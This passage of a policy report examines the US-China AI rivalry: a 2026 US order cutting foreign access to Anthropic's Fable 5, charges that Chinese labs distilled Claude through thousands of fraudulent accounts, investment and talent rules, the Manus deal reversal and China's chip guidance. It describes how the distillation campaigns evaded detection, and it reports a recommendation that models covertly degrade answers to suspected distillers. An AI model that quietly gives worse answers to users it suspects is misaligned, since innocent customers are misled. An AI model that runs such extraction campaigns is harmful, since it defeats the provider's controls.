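But the provision on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, while the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Lutnick did not say which military use he feared, or which controlled product the models' answers would help someone build. The Treasury's sanctions come from a different statute with different definitions. The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the Act sets out for emerging technology.

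BIS's own cloud opinions are the strongest evidence against the order. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote use. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power, but it is weaker evidence because it has not become law and Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, because their access probably is a release. Rozenshtein points out that applying the order to them could have been counterproductive, since some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards may have been foreign.

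Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Its product depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The complaint argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). This claim was especially important because the Act shields most licensing decisions from ordinary challenges to federal agencies.

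Legion also made an argument related to the First Amendment, that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to block. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects even source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Answers in plain English look more like speech than code does. However, Lutnick had relied on a different statute, and the government could say it was restricting a dangerous service rather than an opinion. The argument that access is not a release seems stronger.

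The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, before the court ruled, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a case once the plaintiff has what it asked for, though they can let it continue if the government might easily repeat what it did.

BIS has not issued a general rule on access to models. Its November 2026 rule on remote access controls the supply of chips to data centres, so BIS did not have to treat remote use as an export in itself. The same approach would not cover a model running on chips already in the United States. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for models of concern in a temporary category of its control list, so every lab would know where the limit was.

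Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process President Trump set up in June. A lab deciding when to release a model must therefore consider that a letter could force it to withdraw the model days later. Anthropic does not oppose such a power in principle, but it wants Congress to define the process and set clear standards.

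### How far China was the reason

The rivalry was probably not the main cause of the order. The order applied to every foreign national, and Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, so an order aimed only at China would have changed much less. Kessler said BIS had acted on its evaluation of the risks of the model's "dissemination", which could mean its spread to criminals and many governments. China appeared only as one of several countries in a provision that Lutnick cited.

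However, Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. If the report is correct, the rivalry was part of the cause, but Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. The administration's separate dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude is another possible motive, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

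The rivalry contributed indirectly to Anthropic's loss of control over whom it served. BIS had developed its use of "is informed" letters on chip sales to China, so it had a quick and private tool when it became worried about a model.

### American charges of distillation

Distillation concerns China much more directly. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were collecting their models' answers in coordinated campaigns (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which count exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer.

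| Charge made public | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which says the three labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The June figure comes from a letter Anthropic sent to members of Congress. The September figure, in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), may include some of the exchanges counted in June.

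Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic therefore cannot find such accounts by volume alone and has to notice that thousands of them are being used for the same kinds of work. It traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

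These volumes are large enough to be useful, since DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to pass on R1's reasoning to smaller models. But DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, so the figures do not show that DeepSeek's progress came mainly from Claude.

US agencies made a stronger claim in a joint advisory in September. The NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their strategy, and thought Beijing probably knew about it. They also said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

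Their account of DeepSeek lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. There is therefore good evidence that Chinese labs distil American models on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they depend on doing so.

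Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, argues that the practice makes chip controls more important because a lab needs advanced chips to do it at scale. This is only partly right, because a Chinese lab needs few chips to collect Claude's answers, which Anthropic's own servers produce. It needs many more to train a large model on them.

The three labs accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the charges, and in June Alibaba did not answer questions from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees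 that the technique is common, and labs routinely use it on their own models. But it accuses the Chinese labs of using fake accounts and breaking its terms.

### What Washington did about it

The US government has mostly offered advice. In April 2026 it promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By mid-July the department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The trade truce has protected Chinese labs from one of the few American measures that would hurt them directly. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026)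 reports that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

The September advisory leaves most of the work to American companies. It recommends that they look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could make the copied data less useful, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why.

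A legal ban on Chinese users would probably add little, because American labs already try to keep them out and a large grey market sells them access anyway. Uren describes sellers who register accounts in bulk, forge identity documents and even recruit people in poor countries to pass checks in person. Some resellers charge Chinese customers 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, which they can afford partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. An export rule would restrict Anthropic, which is already trying to stop this trade, more than the resellers who evade its checks. Uren thinks the June order probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because it led Anthropic to shut out everyone.

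### Whether foreign customers turned to open-weight models

The June order gave foreign companies a reason to prefer models that Washington cannot switch off. A business in Toronto that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it within hours on 12 June, but would have kept access to a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen running on its own servers. For some work, customers also had a substitute. Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do what the reported method had got Fable 5 to do.

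There is little evidence that many customers switched. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in Hugging Face downloads before the order. Downloads also don't measure use, and one company may download the same model many times. Airbnb's reliance on Qwen is not evidence that foreigners fear an American cut-off, because Airbnb is American. It more likely chose Qwen for its low price and the freedom to modify it.

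Legion LegalTech sued to get Fable 5 back, telling the court that its loss was "existential" because AI was advancing too fast for it to make up the lost time. That is one company's argument in a lawsuit, but it suggests that older or open-weight models were not good enough replacements for at least some customers. Fable 5 was unavailable for only 19 days, too short a time for most large companies to rebuild a product around another model. A proper test would compare what foreign and American customers spent on closed models before and after June, but the labs keep those sales records private.

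## Investors, customers and staff across the border

American and Chinese rules also limit which investors, customers and staff an AI company can have. Governments wrote most of the rules on investors and staff, but American labs chose on their own to turn away Chinese customers.

### American money in Chinese AI

The US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since 2 January 2025. It argues in *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* that American investors give start-ups prestige as well as money, help to manage them and introduce them to recruits and other investors.

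The rule binds American citizens, permanent residents and companies. It covers share purchases, joint ventures, new operations built from scratch, some loans and some stakes in foreign funds. Investment in AI for certain sensitive uses, such as military ones, is restricted at any size. Otherwise the treatment depends on how much computation goes into training the Chinese company's model:

| Operations used in training | Treatment of the investment |
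|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | Unrestricted |
| More than 10²³, up to 10²⁵ | Lawful, but the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing |
| More than 10²⁵ | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned |

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so an American fund could have invested in a lab that had trained nothing larger, provided the fund notified the Treasury. It could not have invested in a lab whose model needed just over three times as many. Because training runs keep growing, the ban covers more labs each year unless the Treasury raises its fixed thresholds.

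Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is lawful, because the Treasury does not review deals individually. A mistake can bring a civil penalty of twice the deal's value. Investors may still buy publicly traded shares. This fits the Treasury's reasoning, since people who buy shares on an exchange rarely help run the company.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute with the COINS Act. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing rule applies until then, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) explains that the Act adds high-performance computing to the technologies in which investors must report their investments. The Act also lets the Treasury redefine the technical thresholds,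 according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### Reviews of foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. It can review deals that have already closed. ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok, and in 2020 the US government ordered it to sell TikTok's American business. After a 2024 law and a Supreme Court ruling, a joint venture with majority American ownership took over in January 2026, leaving ByteDance with just under 20 per cent.

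China's own review of foreign investment dates from 2021. Foreign investors must file before they take control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as internet services or "key technologies". A stake of less than half counts as control if it gives the investor material influence over the company's decisions. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, or about five months in all. The reviewers can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and the investor cannot appeal.

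Beijing has also begun to discourage smaller American stakes. In April 2026 Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said Chinese regulators had told Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American money unless the government approved it, and had decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance. Beijing worries about losing technology and control to American investors. Because Washington worries that those investors will strengthen Chinese labs, Moonshot has to satisfy both governments before it can take money from an American fund.

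### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little human help. Its founders set up a company in Beijing in 2022 and another in Singapore around 2023. The agent became famous in March 2025, and within weeks the American venture capital firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment and taken a seat on the board. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December it announced that Meta, Facebook's owner, was buying it. Press reports put the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

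The Treasury's rule probably didn't obstruct Meta, because it exempts an American who buys out every Chinese owner. But ten days after the deal was announced, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess it. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to undo the purchase, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). This was the first time China had ordered a completed deal undone under its 2021 rules, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

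The order did not explain why China had authority over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. An analysis published by the legal directory Chambers gives a plausible explanation based on the word "project" in the order. Engineers at the Beijing company had built the early version of Manus, and much of the team later moved abroad. If the reviewers saw the Beijing and Singapore companies as one continuing business, then buying the Singapore company was an indirect foreign investment in China, which Chinese law covers. O'Melveny adds that the reviewers had good reason to use this law, because China's rules on technology exports and data transfers do not let officials reverse a change of ownership.

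Meta and Manus complied. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Tencent and other original shareholders bought the company back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Manus also told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale.

On 8 October Manus's parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent also invested. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had offered. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites reports that Manus had considered a joint venture incorporated in China and that it will not start the process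 of listing in Hong Kong before 2027. Manus is independent again, with Chinese backers, and does not seem to have suffered financially, but its founders lost the freedom to choose its owner.

The rivalry probably explains the order, but not why China has a review system. China had blocked foreign takeovers long before the AI race, including Coca-Cola's bid for the juice maker Huiyuan in 2009. Zhou thinks Beijing may have feared that Manus would strengthen an American competitor, but nobody knows whether Beijing would have approved a Japanese buyer.

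### American labs and Chinese customers

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, but developers there could use its models through its API. In June 2024 it told them it would block their access from 9 July. Chinese companies could still get around such geographical limits through subsidiaries abroad.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, such as China and Russia, wherever those organisations operate. The Decoder called it the first such policy by a major American AI company. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba can no longer buy Claude, but a Singapore company in which Alibaba owns 49 per cent still can. The rule depends on who owns the company, so a Chinese citizen who works for a Canadian bank is unaffected.

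Indirect ownership is harder to judge. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 per cent of a start-up in Jakarta. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company only 36 per cent of the start-up, but it controls the start-up through the Singapore company. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes the concern as control from countries whose laws can force companies to share data or help intelligence services. That is a reason to count the start-up as Chinese.

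An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) also reported. Anthropic had said that week that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million a year would be less than 4 per cent of revenue.

No American law required the ban, but Anthropic may have expected the law to change. The Biden administration had tried to control model weights that January, and the House passed a bill on remote access four months after the ban. A company that acts before the law changes can decide for itself which customers count as Chinese. But the ban did not protect Anthropic from the much broader order of June 2026.

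Anthropic's announcement also gave competition as a motive, warning that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation and then compete with American companies. A lab that expects this has a commercial reason to refuse the sale, whatever it thinks about Chinese intelligence services. But Anthropic gave up assured revenue for a benefit that rival American labs would share, which suggests that security mattered as well.

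American labs also gave up less in China than the size of the market suggests, because a foreign model that answers questions about Chinese politics freely would be unlikely to pass Beijing's security assessment. The blocks also helped Chinese developers. The news agency AFP reported in *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) that the absence of ChatGPT and similar products has spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu.

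### Researchers and engineers

The United States restricts Chinese AI staff mainly through visas and export licences. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, but by August President Trump talked of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. In September Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B work visas, but it applied to every nationality and cannot be attributed to the rivalry.

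A lab may also need a deemed-export licence for a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa. The June 2026 order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models. Labs generally cannot avoid these restrictions by hiring only American citizens, because US law forbids most employers to reject permanent residents over their citizenship. In 2023 the Justice Department warned companies not to use export rules as an excuse for doing so. Applicants on temporary visas lack this protection, so a cautious lab is most likely to turn them away.

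China's limits on travel are less formal. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. During the Manus review, the authorities barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. Chambers, also citing *The Wall Street Journal*, describes the measure as guidance and not a formal exit ban. The Ministry of Commerce said it was unaware of the measure. Such advice can keep people at home as effectively as a ban, and it gives them no published decision to challenge.

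The best-known figures on where researchers work come from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. It defined each person's origin as the country of their first degree. The share of top researchers from China rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022. American institutions employed 42 per cent of top researchers, and 38 per cent of those came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. About 16 per cent of top researchers (0.42 × 0.38) were therefore of Chinese origin and working in America, or roughly a third of all those of Chinese origin.

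Few established Chinese researchers seem to have left the United States. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 top Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. But MacroPolo found that the share of all top researchers working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent between 2019 and 2022. If the strict vetting Aschenbrenner calls for shut out people because they came from China, American labs could lose more than a third of their best researchers, some of them to Chinese competitors.

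### Moving to neutral ground

A company can move its headquarters to escape both countries' rules, but each rule has its own test of nationality. Suppose engineers in Beijing build a product and then move with the company to Singapore. The company's Chinese founders, who are not American residents, own 60 per cent of it, and an American fund owns the rest.

| Rule | What decides nationality | Result for this company |
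|---|---|---|
| US rule on outbound investment | Headquarters, or at least half owned by Chinese companies or citizens | Chinese |
| US chip controls | Location of the headquarters or ultimate parent | Singaporean |
| Anthropic's ban | More than half owned by companies from China | Probably not Chinese |
| China's security review | Where the technology, staff and business came from, judging by Manus | Probably Chinese |

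The best argument that moving abroad still works is that Beijing left Manus alone for months. Manus took American money, moved its team to Singapore and sold to foreign customers from there, and the Chinese government intervened publicly only when Meta bought the company. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, made this point in an article titled *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*. On this view, a company that stays independent can still use Singapore to reach foreign customers and investors.

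Investors in a start-up usually expect to sell or list it eventually. If Beijing can block the sale, an American fund may pay less for its shares or not invest at all. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). Listing may not be easy either, because China's securities regulator is tightening its treatment of companies that hold Chinese businesses through offshore parents, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

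Washington is also making it harder for companies to escape its restrictions by relocating. As Pillsbury notes, the COINS Act will extend the investment rules to foreign companies "subject to the direction or control" of certain Chinese entities or Communist Party figures. Founders therefore could not escape the rules just by cutting their stake to 49 per cent. Since November 2026, a company in Singapore without an American parent has also needed a licence to import advanced chips, whoever its founders are.

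The case against moving is stronger for companies that began in China. A move may still win them foreign customers, but Manus could not choose an American owner even after moving its headquarters and core team. Founders who start abroad have a better chance, because Chinese reviewers would have no earlier business in China to cite. But founders who are Chinese citizens without American residence would have to own less than half of the company to keep it from counting as Chinese under the Treasury's present rule.

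## How the Chinese state steers its AI companies

Most of China's leading AI labs are private companies. The state influences them through plans, permits, procurement and guidance rather than ownership. The Cairo Review calls this approach state steering.

Ownership gives a government more direct power than steering does. Beijing can replace the head of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, but it cannot dismiss DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Regulation is more predictable than steering, because a published rule applies to every company in the same position and each can work out whether it complies. Steering is often a private request to a few companies, or money for those that go along. In practice the tools overlap. Model registration is a form of regulation, but an official who can delay it can use that power to press a company on other matters.

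### The tools

National plans guide officials more than companies. The AI Plus Initiative, which China's cabinet set out in August 2025, aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It gives ministries, provinces and state-owned companies a reason to buy products from Alibaba and DeepSeek, though it does not bind either company. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan of March 2026 deals more with infrastructure. It covers government purchases of computing services, the leasing of compute, model evaluation and a national system for monitoring computing power and directing it to users.

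Model registration affects both when a lab releases a model and what it builds. Baidu, China's largest search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the new registration rules took effect. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

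State funds supply money that private investors may not. In March 2025 Beijing announced a national venture capital fund of about $138 billion, including money it hopes to attract from local governments and private investors. Chan names robotics as one of the fund's key targets. City governments invest too. Also in March, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, an AI lab that Washington had put on its Entity List in January.

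State-owned enterprises also build compute. In September 2025 state television showed a $390 million data centre in Qinghai province. China Unicom, a state telecoms company, had equipped it with about 23,000 Chinese AI chips, most of them from Alibaba's chip unit. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises has pressed them to invest more in compute and to support open-source AI. Labs that need this capacity have a reason to stay on good terms with the state-owned enterprises that own it.

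Government procurement rewards successful companies. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Shenzhen's Futian district began using 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's models for paperwork and public enquiries. Other local governments did much the same.

Communist Party branches and small state shareholdings can give officials a way to influence a company. The Party's constitution calls for a branch in any firm with at least three Party members, and company law requires the firm to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. The state may also buy a small stake with special rights. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That gives officials a say in a company that distributes news and video. However, there is little public evidence that Party branches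 choose how labs train their models.

Informal guidance is the hardest tool to study because officials seldom publish it. For example, officials have advised AI researchers not to visit the United States. The guidance that has hurt companies most is the requests not to buy Nvidia's chips.

### Turning companies away from Nvidia

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. The officials became much firmer after Washington let sales resume in July 2025.

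| Date | What Chinese officials did | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 | Yes |
| August 2025 | Urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work | No |
| September 2025 | Told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for China | No |
| November 2025 | Told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips | No |
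| January 2026 | Told customs agents not to let the H200 in | No |
| July 2026 | Said some companies could buy limited numbers of H200s | No |

The unpublished steps are known only from press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources. The reports fit the public record. Nvidia sold few H20s after Washington allowed their sale, and H200s piled up in Hong Kong.

The Cyberspace Administration complained publicly that Nvidia's H20 chip might contain a "backdoor" for tracking it or shutting it down, which Nvidia denied. The worry had some basis, because some members of the US Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location, but Beijing published no evidence of a backdoor.

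The November 2025 guidance was the strictest. Reuters reported that state-funded data centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign AI chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also offered incentives, cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese chips, according to the *Financial Times*. The cuts offset those chips' higher electricity use.

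Beijing had two good reasons to intervene. Washington had cut off China's supply of the H20 in April 2025 with a single letter and could do so again, and Huawei needed customers. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Buyers avoid chips that lack well-tested software, and the software stays poor because few people use the chips. Beijing can break this cycle by telling Alibaba and ByteDance to buy Chinese chips. Chan reports that Chinese labs now work closely with Huawei and Cambricon, another chip designer, to fit their hardware and software together, and that Huawei's newer chips are easier to use with CUDA programs.

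Government guidance can send Huawei more orders but cannot quickly increase its supply of chips, because Chinese chip designers depend on a few Chinese factories. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned 500,000 AI chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame all stressed their use of domestic suppliers after the November 2026 American rule also tightened controls on foreign chip manufacturing. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that the manufacturer SMIC was already running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

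### What it cost the labs

In the best-known case, officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on them and ran into persistent technical problems, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model. The problems were one reason R2 missed its planned release in May.

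Training is harder than inference for an immature chip, because one fault can stop thousands of connected chips, while in inference an operator can work around a bad one. In the state-run *Global Times*, a Chinese analyst says Ascend and Cambricon chips can handle many inference tasks, while another expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). DeepSeek's V4-Pro runs on several Ascend systems, but that does not show that DeepSeek trained it on them.

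Other labs have managed to train on Chinese chips. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. The company had little lawful access to new Nvidia chips because it was on the US Entity List, so US restrictions influenced that choice more than Chinese policy did.

Officials seem to have accepted that Chinese chips are less suited to training than to inference. According to AsiaOne, citing a report in *The Information*, the July 2026 guidance let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek seek permission to buy H200s for training but urged them to use Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing would have little reason to allow these purchases if it thought Chinese chips were good enough for training.

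The 600,000 H200s held back in Hong Kong would add roughly 18 per cent to Chinese companies' AI compute. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that these companies would have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centres at the end of 2026. An analyst cited by Kok and colleagues estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI compute, which implies a total equivalent to about 3.3 million H100s. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, so the chips can be counted one for one. The projection and the 30 per cent share are both estimates, but the loss is clearly large for labs that say they lack compute.

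Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent data-centre capacity from these competitors.

The big companies still want Nvidia's products and have ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can no longer promise them much. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export compliance.

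### Controls on rare earths

China has also built export controls that resemble the American ones. Since April 2025 exporters to any destination have needed a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for many products made from them. These metals are used in strong magnets for motors and disk drives, and in the metal targets that chip factories use to deposit thin films. European manufacturers soon faced delays, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*.

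On 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced much broader controls. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies trading outside China would need a licence for certain foreign-made magnets, targets and components if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. A German company selling a €1,000 motor part to South Korea would have needed MOFCOM's permission if the part's magnet contained €1 of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold for foreign products is 25 per cent, 250 times as high.

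MOFCOM would in principle refuse export licences for military users, companies on its export-control lists, and subsidiaries in which a company on those lists held at least half the shares. It would decide case by case on items for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* finds the rule's technical limits almost identical to those in American rules. A companion notice also covered sharing rare-earth technology with foreigners through teaching, hiring or joint research, even inside China, much as American deemed-export rules do.

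Most of Notice 61 never took effect, because Beijing suspended it under the Busan truce. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. Pillsbury lists the April 2025 licence requirements as still valid after the truce, although the White House had described the truce as effectively lifting the controls. The latest extension leaves those requirements in place.

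These rare-earth controls affect AI labs only indirectly. MOFCOM does not require a rare-earth licence for finished electronic goods that contain magnets, so OpenAI can still import ordinary servers. The pressure falls on makers of chips, machinery and components. The controls helped Chinese companies, since Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries as part of the same truce. It is hard to say how much the controls contributed to that concession, because tariffs and farm purchases were also being negotiated.

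### Controls on technology and on compliance with foreign law

China also restricts what its own companies may sell or share. Its catalogue of controlled technologies bans some exports and requires permission for many others. In August 2020, while President Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation technology based on data analysis to the catalogue. A Chinese trade law professor said at the time that this could cover TikTok's algorithm, according to BestHub's *Will TikTok’s Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* The change gave Beijing a veto over the sale.

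Outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 close off other ways of moving technology abroad. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* explains that the rules cover licences, technical services and technology that a Chinese company contributes in exchange for shares in a foreign one. Investments involving sensitive technology or data also face a security review, and officials can order an investor who breaks the review rules to sell the stake. The rules came two months after the Manus decision and give officials a clearer basis for stopping a similar move early. Since September, the government has also been able to stop citizens who break technology-export rules from leaving China if the breach may endanger industrial or technological security.

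For foreign companies, obeying American law may mean breaking Chinese law. In a case that the Supreme People's Court publicised in June 2026, a Singaporean shipping company refused to deliver cargo because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese sender. A Shanghai court ordered it to compensate the buyer, even though Singaporean law governed the contract. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) also reports that in August Beijing banned dealings with seven American entities active in advanced technology. The shipping case gives cloud companies more reason to worry that they could lose in court for following American chip rules, though it does not mean that they would.

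### Military-civil fusion

US officials often justify chip controls by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy that dates from 2007, under President Hu Jintao. Xi Jinping later made it central to defence planning. The policy aims to open civilian technology to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and to make state-owned arms companies compete with private suppliers. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but the policy's goals seem unchanged.

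The best public data comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Average value |
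|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | Fewer than private vendors | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $161,438 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership, so the PLA buys from private companies. But state-owned companies won the larger contracts, and most of the top suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutes with military ties. The 2,090 contract notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, about 1 per cent of what Alibaba planned to spend on AI over three years. The true total is higher because the data excludes classified contracts.

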